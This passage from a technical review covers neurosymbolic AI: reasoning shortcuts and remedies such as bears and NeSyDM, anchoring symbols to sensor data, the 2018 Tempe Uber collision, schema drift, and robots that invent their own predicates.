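Contrastive learning has a similar effect and is easier to train. Developers make altered copies of an image, for example by shifting a digit slightly, and train the network to give the copies the same concepts and other images different ones. This discourages merging, but there is no proof that it reduces the number of shortcuts, and a one-to-one swap still satisfies the objective. The alterations must also preserve the meaning of the image, which turning a 6 upside down would not do, because it would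 become a 9.

If the surviving mapping is one-to-one, developers can rename the concepts after training by comparing them with a few labelled examples. For example, if a network labels every 4 as a 3 and labels nothing else as a 3, developers only need to rename that output. Renaming cannot separate merged concepts, because their shared output does not show which digit was in the image.

### Processing objects separately

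Processing each digit separately stops a network from outputting the digits in the wrong order. With complete data, this alone removed every shortcut in the 2023 experiments. Separate processing also lets the network apply what it learns from a digit's label in one pair to every other pair.

Reading each object separately does not rule out any of the 60 mappings in the digit example, because that count already assumes separate reading. It also does not stop a network from swapping two names. A car's network that processes each person and traffic light individually can still label every person a red light. Separate reading also requires the positions of objects, which people rarely label in dashcam images, and an object detector that supplies them introduces its own errors.

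The way a system connects its network to the rules also affects how often it learns shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* reports that linking each network output to exactly one logical symbol led to significantly fewer shortcuts on handwritten-digit tasks than methods based on soft probabilities.

### How the remedies perform in practice

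The counts above apply to perfect training, and real training can do much worse. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies on the task with only even-even and odd-odd pairs. One was to label only the digits 4 and 9, which in theory is enough to determine all ten digits. Another was an entropy penalty, which pushes the network to use all concept values about equally often. The table gives concept scores out of 100.

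| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction cannot prevent a complete swap of even and odd digits, because every digit still gets a different value. The failure of the concept labels is more worrying, because in theory they rule out every shortcut. For Logic Tensor Networks, the labels interfered with the main objective, so the researchers had to give them very little weight. The semantic loss method benefited least from combining remedies, probably because its answers come from an extra neural layer that can compensate for wrong concepts.

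The 2025 overview summarises results for ten remedies on four groups of tasks. "Yes" means a remedy prevented all shortcuts, "no" means it did not, and a dash means nobody had evaluated it.

| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Geometric patterns | Simple 3D objects | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prototypes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pseudo-labels from abduction | Yes | – | – | No |
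| Entropy penalty | – | – | – | No |
| Several tasks | Yes | – | – | – |
| Reconstruction | Yes | – | – | – |
| Separate processing | – | No | – | – |
| Added rules | – | – | – | – |
| Contrastive learning | – | – | – | – |
| Smoothing | – | – | – | – |

Smoothing (last row) stops the extractor from becoming certain of any one reading, but the extractor may still split its probability among several wrong ones. The "yes" for reconstruction is too strong, because reconstruction failed on the even-and-odd task.

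Four of the ten remedies were tested on BDD-OIA, and none removed every shortcut. Concept supervision failed partly because the dataset's labels are poor. The entropy penalty still raised DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA from 39.4 to 48.1 without lowering its action score, and it required almost no extra resources.

### Making the system doubt its own concepts

When removing every shortcut is impractical, developers can try to make the system uncertain about the concepts that shortcuts affect. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) proposed choosing, among all extractors that give the right answers, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how widely an extractor spreads its probability over different concept values. The chosen extractor should be confident when only one reading of the concepts explains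 the answers, and should divide its probability between readings when several do.

Their method, bears, trains several extractors and averages their predictions. An extra term during training pushes the extractors toward different shortcuts. In the driving example, one extractor might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". For a pedestrian, the average then gives each label a probability of 0.5. Both labels require a stop, so the car still stops with certainty. The two extractors label green lights the same way, so the average stays confident about those.

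This uncertainty is useful when the rules change. In an emergency, an ambulance using only the first extractor would drive at the pedestrian with full confidence. Averaging the two extractors gives "go" and "stop" a probability of 0.5 each, which could trigger a slower, more careful response.

Marconato and colleagues tested bears with three kinds of hybrid on four datasets, including BDD-OIA. Bears made the systems' confidence in their concepts a better guide to whether those concepts were right, and it improved this more than other standard methods for estimating uncertainty did. Five to ten extractors are enough in practice, according to the 2025 overview, but training them still takes a lot of computation. The method also depends on the extractors disagreeing, because if they all learn the same shortcut, their average is as confident as any one of them.

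### Why independence prevents doubt

A single extractor usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because most hybrids treat concepts as independent to make inference faster. The overview gives the example of a network that must say whether two handwritten bits differ, and can swap 0 and 1 without affecting its answers. Given an image of a 1 followed by a 0, a system that represented this uncertainty correctly would assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The bits differ in both pairs, so the answer would still be certain.

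If the system treats the bits as independent, it can only give each bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1. Each of the four pairs then gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which don't fit the answer. The probability of "different" therefore falls from 1 to 0.5, and the loss rises from 0 to −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Training then pushes the system back towards certainty, as in the earlier case of the pedestrian and the red light. Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that the independence assumption prevents this kind of awareness for most reasoning layers.

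Each extractor in bears also treats concepts as independent, but the average of their predictions can represent dependence between concepts. If one extractor is certain of (1, 0) and the other of (0, 1), the average gives no probability to the impossible pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

NeSyDM, a later method by van Krieken and colleagues, achieves this with a single diffusion model. The model starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps. In the two-bit task, it could first choose 0 or 1 for the first bit with equal probability, then the opposite value for the second. Within each step it treats the concepts as independent, so it can reuse existing fast inference methods. According to the overview, NeSyDM matched or improved on bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

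Better uncertainty estimates also help in active learning, where people label the concepts the system is least sure about. Marconato and colleagues found that correcting shortcuts took fewer concept labels with the uncertainty estimates from bears than with DeepProbLog's own. An ordinary hybrid is often confident about the concepts that need labels, so it selects the wrong ones for labeling.

### Whether foundation models solve the problem

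Stein and colleagues conclude from their comparison of trained and prompted hybrids that developers rarely need to train concept extractors any more. The training data of a foundation model, a large model pretrained on general data, already includes many captioned images of pedestrians and red lights, which work somewhat like concept supervision. The model is also never trained on the reasoning program's answers, so training doesn't reward it for misreading an image in a way that happens to produce the right answer.

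They support this by examining cases in which a trained hybrid answered correctly and a prompted one did not. The trained system had the right symbols in none of these cases on the family-relationship task, 14 per cent on the simple-object task and 16 per cent on the leaf task. It usually reached the right answer through wrong symbols, which Stein and colleagues call symbol hallucination. In one case it invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which led a flawed program to the correct answer. Stein and colleagues found this in the trained networks, although the overview describes it as a problem of prompted language models.

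For the leaf task, people judged the symbols. A majority disagreed with the trained network about the leaf's edge in 59 per cent of cases and about its shape in 60 per cent. The judges barely agreed with each other about texture, so photographs may not show enough for anyone to ground that concept reliably. Prompted systems were also less affected by slight noise in the images. Their accuracy fell by 6 points on both handwritten arithmetic and leaves, while the trained systems' accuracy fell by 21 and 11 points respectively.

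On this evidence, the trained systems' lead on some tasks came partly from shortcuts. Stein and colleagues selected cases in which the trained system had won, so their results do not establish that prompted models usually get the symbols right. In two 2025 studies cited in the overview, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, foundation models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Pretrained CLIP features also did not improve a network's concepts in the rsbench driving test.

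These results come from older models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. A prompted model's mistakes are also easier to find than shortcuts learned in training, which leave the answers correct. If a prompted model misses a pedestrian, the car may fail to stop, and an ordinary accuracy test would detect that error. This advantage shrinks if developers fine-tune the foundation model on final answers, because doing so restores the incentive to misread symbols.

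Foundation models can also label concepts for a smaller extractor that is fast enough to run in a car. This makes concept supervision much cheaper, but the smaller network may learn the foundation model's mistakes. A person still has to compare a sample of the labels with the images, particularly for concepts such as "pedestrian", where a mistake could kill someone.

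## Keeping a symbolic schema in step with sensor data

A concept extractor can learn from good labels what a pedestrian looks like, but the labels don't specify how close a person must be to count as "in the path" of a car, or what to do about a horse on the road. The surroundings, sensors and schema also keep changing after training. A car or robot can therefore have correctly trained concepts and still work from a false description of the world.

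### Turning measurements into categories

The statement inPathOf(p1, car1) is either true or false, but a sensor supplies a distance. Suppose a developer decides that a person is in the car's path when less than 1.5 metres from its centre line. The statement is then true for a person at 1.45 metres and false for one at 1.55 metres, although the danger is nearly the same. If the measurements are noisy and someone stands still at exactly 1.5 metres, the statement will be true in about half the camera frames.

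Developers can suppress this flicker by ignoring small or brief changes. In *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019), an agent that moves foam blocks with a robot arm ignores movements of less than 2 centimetres and accepts a new object only after it has been visible for a second. Mininger and Laird tuned these values by hand, because a low threshold makes the agent spend time on noise and a high one makes it miss real changes. A one-second delay does little harm on a tabletop, but a car travelling at 44 mph covers about 20 metres in that time.

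Fuzzy logic lets a system postpone applying a threshold. Andersson, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (1999) used fuzzy sets to match symbols for cars to uncertain images from an unmanned helicopter. In the driving example, the truth of inPathOf could fall steadily from 1 at a distance of 1 metre to 0 at 2 metres, which gives 0.55 for the person at 1.45 metres and 0.45 for the person at 1.55. The car must still brake or not brake, so the system needs a threshold when it acts, but by then it can also take speed and other evidence into account.

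### Objects without a category

A detector whose only named classes are pedestrians, cars and traffic lights has to label a horse as one of these or put it in a category such as "other". Using "other" avoids a false label but helps little if no rule mentions that category.

A larger ontology has fewer gaps but still has some. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) used an ontology of about 9,000 concepts, built over three decades, and a lexicon of about 30,000 word senses. They gave their system nine sentences on how to replace a fuse on a ship. It flagged six unknown words, including "fuse", "bin" and "holder", and two missing senses of words it already had. A language model then proposed entries for them.

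An unknown word is easy to detect because it is not in the lexicon. An unknown object is harder to detect because a network can classify it with high confidence. For example, one image might be at distances 1 and 3 from two prototypes, and another at distances 20 and 22. The prototype formula from the previous section gives both images a probability of 0.88 for the nearer concept because it only compares the two candidates, even though the second image resembles neither. A novelty detector therefore needs to check the distances themselves, and someone has to choose the distance beyond which an object counts as new.

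A system that detects something new can ask for help. In an example from Bajaj and colleagues, a survey drone meets an object it cannot identify and questions its operator. The system can also investigate for itself. In *SCOPE* (2026), an agent builds a symbolic description from images and its task, then decides whether to plan immediately or first explore and handle objects to add to the description. A car with one second left to brake has no time to do either, so it needs a safe default for unknown objects.

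Explicit rules can make it easier for an agent to adapt once a change in the environment is known. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) found that agents with a symbolic world model needed fewer interactions with a changed environment, because they could revise only the affected rules and then practise in the revised model instead of the environment. However, the symbolic model in WorldCloner, the system tested, was imperfect, and it helped only because the change had disrupted the agent's learned behaviour so badly.

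### The wrong level of detail

Nirenburg and colleagues accept an existing concept whenever it supports the inferences a task needs, even if the fit is imperfect. Their system therefore represented a fuse holder as a container whose function is to hold things. This representation is good enough for the instruction "insert the fuse into the holder". But a robot with no other knowledge of fuse holders might also consider using one to hold spilled coolant.

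Each concept needs labels and upkeep, so adding one for every distinction is not a solution either. Many robots instead describe the same place at several levels. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) describes models that stack surfaces, objects, places, rooms and whole buildings, so that a route planner can use rooms while a gripper uses surfaces. In the most common design, information flows mainly upwards, so mistakes in the geometry reach the symbols, and knowledge about the symbols rarely helps to correct them.

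The right level can also change during a task. When a robot cuts an apple, one object becomes two. Similarly, a schema could represent a person pushing a bicycle either as one road user or as a pedestrian and a bicycle.

### Keeping one symbol attached to one object

A detector can recognise a cup in each of two images without establishing whether it is the same cup. *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) defined anchoring as creating and maintaining the link between the symbol for a physical object and the sensor data that come from that object. Anchoring concerns individual objects such as cup-22, whereas Harnad's symbol grounding problem also covers general terms such as "blue".

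Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe a working version. A percept is a set of measurements that the system assumes come from one object. A table connects each predicate to measurable values, for example "green" to a range of colours. For each object, the system keeps an anchor

α(t) = (symbol, percept, signature),

where t is the time and the signature holds the best current estimates of the object's properties. The operation Acquire creates an anchor for a percept that matches no existing one. Find looks for an object that fits a description, such as "the green cup". Track attaches new percepts to an existing anchor as time passes.

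Coradeschi and Loutfi illustrate this with a robot that patrols a corridor with a camera and an electronic nose. It saw two garbage cans, created the anchors Gar-1 and Gar-2, and went to smell each can. When the camera later produced a new percept for the first can, Track attached it to Gar-1, which kept the recorded smell. Someone then added a third can and later took it away. Its anchor lost "life" each time the robot expected to see the can and did not, until the system deleted the anchor. Coradeschi and Loutfi admit that it is unclear when deletion is right, because a percept can be missing whether the object is hidden or gone.

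Mininger and Laird describe five ways that anchors can go wrong. An anchor may stand for nothing, a real object may have no anchor, or the system may create a new anchor for an object that already has one. Several objects may also share an anchor, or several anchors may stand for one object. Mininger and Laird tested the effects of these errors by giving a robot arm tasks such as finding the heaviest of six blocks. The robot could learn a block's weight only by placing the block on a scale, so it had to remember which block was which.

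The version that relied on its tracker alone failed every time, even when the blocks were unstacked and each had its own place. The arm hid a block while moving it, and the block reappeared elsewhere as a new object of unknown weight. Telling the tracker where the arm had put the block fixed this easy case. Stacked blocks also required reasoning about hidden objects. The version that did both and could also handle merged and split objects performed well throughout. The experiment had only four runs of each combination. The method slows down beyond 10 to 15 objects and cannot detect when the tracker has swapped the names of two objects.

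A robot's own actions can also make its map out of date. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that moves a ball from under a table, receives another instruction about the ball, and searches under the table again because it is still using the original map. The paper proposes updating the map with the predicted result of each action, then correcting it with new images. This does not cover changes that other people make out of the robot's sight, such as moving a chair while the robot is in another room.

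### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified her.

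The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal that depended on its category. For example, it generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. When an object's category changed, the software stopped using that object's previous positions.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Earlier positions | Predicted path |
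|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, first detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None, treated as new | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Dropped | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Used | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Dropped at each switch | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Dropped | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Used | Along the next lane |
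| 1.5 | Other | Dropped | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Dropped | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet, and the system tracked her until the collision. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it repeatedly discarded the positions that would have shown her moving across the road. When the category briefly stayed the same, the goal attached to it was wrong, so the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

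The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, based on their measured speed and direction, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It assigned no goal to objects in the category "other" either, and treated them as stationary. Uber had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and operator training covered these encounters.

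The software classified the situation as an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to guard against false alarms. By then, the hardest braking the design allowed could not have prevented the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard only to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

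Misclassification was one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was streaming a video on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber's categories and their goals amounted to a small schema, whether or not anyone had written it as an ontology. In terms of anchoring, the software treated the category as part of an object's identity, so a new label in effect produced a new object. The corridor robot, by contrast, kept a can's recorded smell when the can's visual data changed.

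Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through the revised software, which classified the woman correctly about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the positions helped. Volvo also simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

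### Sensors that change

The records show no sign that worn or faulty sensors caused the crash. Uber calibrated the sensors about every six months and after any replacement, most recently five days before the crash, and the system reported no failures. In other cases, a dirty lens or a new camera can change the data even when the scene is the same. If a replacement camera makes amber lights look slightly redder, an extractor trained on the old camera's images may start to report amber lights as red.

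*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels y between one time and the next:

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y).

Face recognition, for example, had to adapt when people began wearing masks during the coronavirus pandemic. The joint distribution of inputs X and labels y is P(X) P(y | X), so either factor can drift. More snow changes P(X), the distribution of images a car receives. If developers decide that a person on an electric scooter now counts as a pedestrian, P(y | X) changes while the images stay the same. Monitoring only the images will miss the second change.

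Different causes of a shift in the data need different repairs. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) reports that common monitoring tools detect shifts but do not separate changes in meaning from other statistical changes. A diagnosis code may become more frequent because more people are ill, because AI software influences how staff record illnesses, or because the hospital has adopted a new edition of the code system. The paper proposes a monitor that sorts alerts by cause, but it demonstrates the monitor on synthetic data and says to expect some misclassification and a continuing need for human review.

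### Revised schemas and old detectors

After a crash like the one in Tempe, an engineer could add the category PersonWithBicycle ⊑ Pedestrian to an ontology in a few minutes. The trained network would still have no output for it, and the old training images would still have labels such as "bicycle". Any rule about the new category would have no effect until someone relabelled images and retrained the network. *Taxonomy Maintenance In The Wild Over Evolving Scholarly Data* (2026) describes the same difficulty in classifying research papers. When the hierarchy of categories changes, the correct labels also change, so developers cannot simply retrain on the old ones.

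A missing output is easy to notice. The failure in the scooter example is more dangerous because the symbol keeps its name and the rules continue to run, but the network still applies the old definition. Recording the schema version each detector was trained on would expose the mismatch.

Several programs can also use different versions of a schema at once. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that, in tests of a factory analytics platform, nothing ensured that the agents shared one version of the domain definitions, so one agent could use an old hierarchy of work stations while another used a new one. Agents could also call the same station "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", though only one of these names matched the ontology.

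### How small errors add up

Suppose that a description of a scene contains 50 predicates, each of which is right 98 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the whole description is right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The average description contains one error. For the whole description to be right 95 per cent of the time, each predicate would have to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

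Real errors are often related. Fog, for example, can hide every object in a scene at once. Suppose each of the 50 predicates is right 98 per cent of the time. If they always failed together, the whole description would be right 98 per cent of the time and useless in the remaining 2 per cent. If the errors were instead spread out so that every scene contained exactly one, no description would ever be entirely right, even though each predicate would be just as accurate.

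Few decisions need all 50 predicates. The rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian in its path uses two. If each is 98 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, both are right at the same time about 96 per cent of the time. For a car, frequent updates matter more than the number of predicates. A predicate with the same accuracy, updated ten times a second, is wrong once every five seconds on average. In Uber's design, one brief change in an object's category was enough for the system to discard the object's earlier positions.

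Errors also compound when a language model writes facts into a database. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) found that models often changed the names of relations, turning "birth_place" into "was_born_in" or "place_of_birth". If a model uses the right name 70 per cent of the time, the chance that ten entries will all use it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Accepting only names from a fixed vocabulary almost eliminated the problem, although the recorded birthplace can still be wrong.

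### One contradictory reading

Some errors do more than make one statement false. Suppose that a detector reports a single traffic light, l1, as both red and green, which the toy ontology forbids. Classical logic then allows the following proof:

1. GreenLight(l1), from the detector.
2. RedLight(l1), from the detector.
3. ¬GreenLight(l1), from line 2 and the disjointness axiom.
4. GreenLight(l1) ∨ RoadClear, from line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is.
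5. RoadClear, from lines 3 and 4.

The same steps would also prove that the road is blocked, because none of them depends on the road. Ontology reasoners usually check for contradictions first and report an error if they find one. The car then gets no answers, even to questions unrelated to the light.

One repair is to use probabilities. If the detector gives red a probability of 0.9 and green 0.8, and treats them as independent, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.72. The system removes it and rescales the rest:

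| State of the light | Before | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Green only | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.07 |

The result is usable, but rescaling hides that the system discarded 72 per cent of the probability. Developers should log that figure, because a high value suggests that a sensor or an axiom is wrong. The method also fails if the detector is completely certain of both colours, because no probability is then left to rescale.

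Another repair drops as few assertions as possible. Removing either "red" or "green" restores consistency, and a cautious system accepts only what follows in both cases. It can still conclude that l1 is a traffic light and, if a pedestrian is in the car's path, that the car must stop, because neither conclusion depends on the light's colour. The colour stays undecided, so the car needs a default such as stopping. With k separate conflicts of this kind, there are 2ᵏ ways to restore consistency, which can make the cautious answer slow to compute.

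Paraconsistent logic keeps both readings but prevents the contradiction from spreading. In a common version, a statement can be true, false, both or neither. "The light is green" would be both true and false, and the step to line 5 would no longer be valid. However, that step is often useful. A robot that knows an object is a cup or a bowl, and then learns that it is not a cup, would normally conclude that it is a bowl, but that conclusion does not always follow in this logic. The logic also does not determine what the car should do about the light.

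For a car whose detectors give only yes-or-no answers, the cautious repair with a safe default seems the most suitable of the three. If the detectors give reliable confidence scores, probabilities make better use of them. None of the three establishes the light's real colour, which requires another observation. Mininger and Laird's agent compares its beliefs with new sensor data and uses knowledge of objects to explain a conflict. It normally assumes that two objects cannot occupy the same space, but makes an exception for milk in a refrigerator. When the conflict is in the ontology itself, Nirenburg and colleagues' system refers it to a person, because some contradictions are legitimate exceptions, such as penguins in an ontology where birds fly.

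### Ontologies for robots and sensors

KnowRob, a widely used knowledge system for household robots that dates from 2009, addresses part of the problem by computing some predicates from current data when a query arrives. *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (2023) explains that this lets a robot reason about perceptual data in the same way as about stored symbols. A robot that computes On(cup, table) from the cup's current position doesn't rely on a fact it stored an hour ago, but its answer can still be wrong if its estimate of that position is inaccurate.

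*RoboSherlock* (2019) extended KnowRob's ontology, which builds on the open version of Cyc, with descriptions of how objects look and which visual features the robot's programs can detect. The system can then reason about which detectors suit a given object. These descriptions can also reveal some gaps between schema and sensors, such as a rule that needs a property no detector recognises.

The IEEE standard 1872-2015 provides a core vocabulary for robotics so that different systems use terms in the same way. According to *An ontology-based approach to data exchanges for robot navigation on construction sites* (2021), other projects have built on it, including an ontology for robotic orthopaedic surgery. A common definition of "robot" or "sensor" helps two programs exchange data, but it provides no way to check whether either program has classified an object correctly. *Formal Specification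 and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) found little evidence of software tools to support robot ontologies.

The Semantic Sensor Network ontology (SSN), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes where a measurement came from. For a river, it can record the property observed, such as flow speed, and the sensor, procedure and time. An additional module describes a sensor's capabilities and operating conditions. A program could use these records to detect that a camera has been replaced, or that a reading was taken outside the sensor's rated conditions.

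SSN has itself needed upkeep. Users found the original too complex, so the W3C introduced a lighter core, SOSA, in the 2017 version. Work on a new edition began in 2023, and the W3C's *Semantic Sensor Network Ontology* (2025) is a public draft that remains compatible with old descriptions. The new edition was still a working draft in September 2026, when one of its editors, Moreira de Sousa, announced the draft and asked for comments in *SOSA/SSN 2.0 first working draft* (2026).

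Reports from deployments suggest that larger knowledge bases need more upkeep. *WikiKV* (2026), which describes a storage system for large document collections, found that knowledge bases became unmaintainable beyond about 10,000 entries unless a systematic process reorganised them. New top-level categories made every search harder, the number of pages and links kept growing, and outdated or unread entries accumulated. Wikidata, the public knowledge base associated with Wikipedia, is so large that finding faults through a full structural analysis would take too much computation. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) therefore uses a language model to flag entries whose text differs sharply from that of their parent categories.

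These reports concern databases of text, so their figures do not apply directly to a car or a household robot. Evidence from robots is scarcer. Giberna and colleagues' list of open problems includes long-term maintenance at scale and propagating the uncertainty of learned perception to the symbols. They also find a lack of datasets and tests that measure whether a better world model improves a robot's performance when its surroundings change.

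## Agents that learn their own predicates

A hand-written schema may contain symbols that the sensors cannot detect and lack symbols that the task needs. In predicate invention, the agent instead creates predicates from its own data, each with a classifier that determines when it is true. Most of this research concerns robots that already have skills, such as picking up a cup, and must work out how to combine them.

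### Which symbols a set of skills requires

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, showed that an agent's skills determine which symbols it needs for planning. In their example, a robot must fetch a key and open a lock. If it has skills for approaching both objects, picking up the key and opening the lock, it needs only four true-or-false symbols: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it is holding the key, and whether the lock is open. A larger room or an extra camera would make the skills harder to build, but the same four symbols would be enough.

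They define a symbol as a name for a classifier τ and for the set of states that it accepts:

Z = {s : τ(s) is true}.

Let I(o) be the set of states in which skill o can run. If the robot starts somewhere in Z₀, let Z₁ be the set of states it could reach by running skill o₁. The robot can be certain of completing the plan "o₁, then o₂" exactly when

Z₀ ⊆ I(o₁) and Z₁ ⊆ I(o₂).

Each additional skill in a plan adds one more condition to check. Symbols for where each skill can run and what effects it has are therefore sufficient to check any plan, and they are necessary because any other correct check would have to express the same conditions.

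Suppose the robot sometimes picks up the key by the wrong end and then cannot open the lock. Z₁ then lies only partly inside I(o₂), so the plan might fail. The robot needs a symbol that distinguishes the two grips, and a human designer could easily overlook it.

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez show in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* that the only symbols an agent needs for planning are those that describe the preconditions and effects of its actions. They conclude that this removes the problem of designing symbols. That is true for planning, but people also want symbols for things a robot should avoid. If a delivery robot drives equally well over carpet and wet paint, it can plan its route without a symbol for wet paint. It would then have no predicate for stating a rule against driving over wet paint.

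Learned predicates also don't come with readable names. In one experiment, a robot could pick up a bottle in a cupboard only when the door was open, so it learned from its sensor data a symbol that was true when the door was open. People had to inspect the states in which the symbol was true to see what it meant.

### From demonstrations to a plan

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to supply both names and classifiers for predicates. Their method, pix2pred, learns from a few demonstrations, each containing images from before and after every skill and the names of the skills and objects. People also supply a few initial predicates, including those that describe the goals.

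The model first lists statements that might matter in each demonstration, such as cooked(patty1), along with synonyms and opposites. A program then discards statements about objects that are not there and replaces the remaining objects with variables, so that cooked can apply to any patty. This often produces more than 100 predicates.

The model then labels each predicate true, false or unknown in every image. To help it notice changes, the prompt includes the previous image, its labels and the skill used between the two images. Pix2pred treats "unknown" as false, so a statement about an object can become false just because the object is hidden from the camera.

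Finally, a search selects a small set of predicates. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a planning score, until the gains become too small. To score a set, a program groups the uses of each skill by their effects and turns each group into a rule. In the simulated tasks, a condition became part of a rule if it held beforehand in at least 80 per cent of cases. One rule from a burger-making game, slightly simplified, was:

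Cook(robot, patty, grill) requires On(patty, grill) and empty_hands(robot), and makes cooked(patty) true.

A standard planner can combine such rules to reach new goals. The system needs the selection step, because it failed entirely when it kept every proposed predicate. It also did worse when the vision-language model chose the predicates directly.

Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, after giving it six human demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table and ten of using a juicer. They compared it with a vision-language model that planned directly from images and the same demonstrations. The results table shows how many correct plans each system produced from three starting states.

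| Change from training | Table, pix2pred | Table, direct | Juicer, pix2pred | Juicer, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New room | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First new goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second new goal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Pix2pred's advantage was largest on goals that required combining steps from different demonstrations. Both systems used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and current models would probably be much better than it at planning without learned rules. All of pix2pred's failures on the real robot came from predicates that were given the wrong truth values during the test, so better image recognition would help pix2pred too.

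In about half the test tasks in the burger game, the robot started with something in its hand, which never happened in the demonstrations. The direct planner tried to pick up another object without putting the first one down. Pix2pred had invented a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner dealt with the held object first.

### Learning classifiers from the effects of actions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, train a small neural network for each predicate instead of asking a vision-language model for its truth value. In their system, UniPred, a language model guesses whether each skill makes a predicate true (+1), makes it false (−1) or leaves it unchanged (0). For "the hand is empty", a correct guess would include

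pick up = −1, put down = +1, push the box = 0.

This guess provides training labels, so no one has to label images. The network should output "true" before each pick-up and "false" after it. If the language model wrongly guesses that pushing the box fills the hand, similar images get contradictory labels and the network's error stays high. UniPred reports the error to the language model, which proposes a different pattern. A search selects the most useful predicates, as in pix2pred.

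Some conditions concern many objects at once. For example, a robot should wipe a table only when no toys are left on it. UniPred uses the predicates for individual toys to compute whether any are left. It solved none of the simulated table-cleaning tasks without this step, but 93 per cent of the unfamiliar ones with it.

Wang and colleagues also compared planning from real images, using 20 demonstrations for each kind of task. The table gives success rates on unfamiliar tasks.

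| System | Cleaning a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92% | 98% |
| Pix2pred, given correct predicates | 33% | 18% |
| Pix2pred, also given some correct truth values | 73% | 87% |
| Direct planning with hand-written constraints | 11% | 30% |

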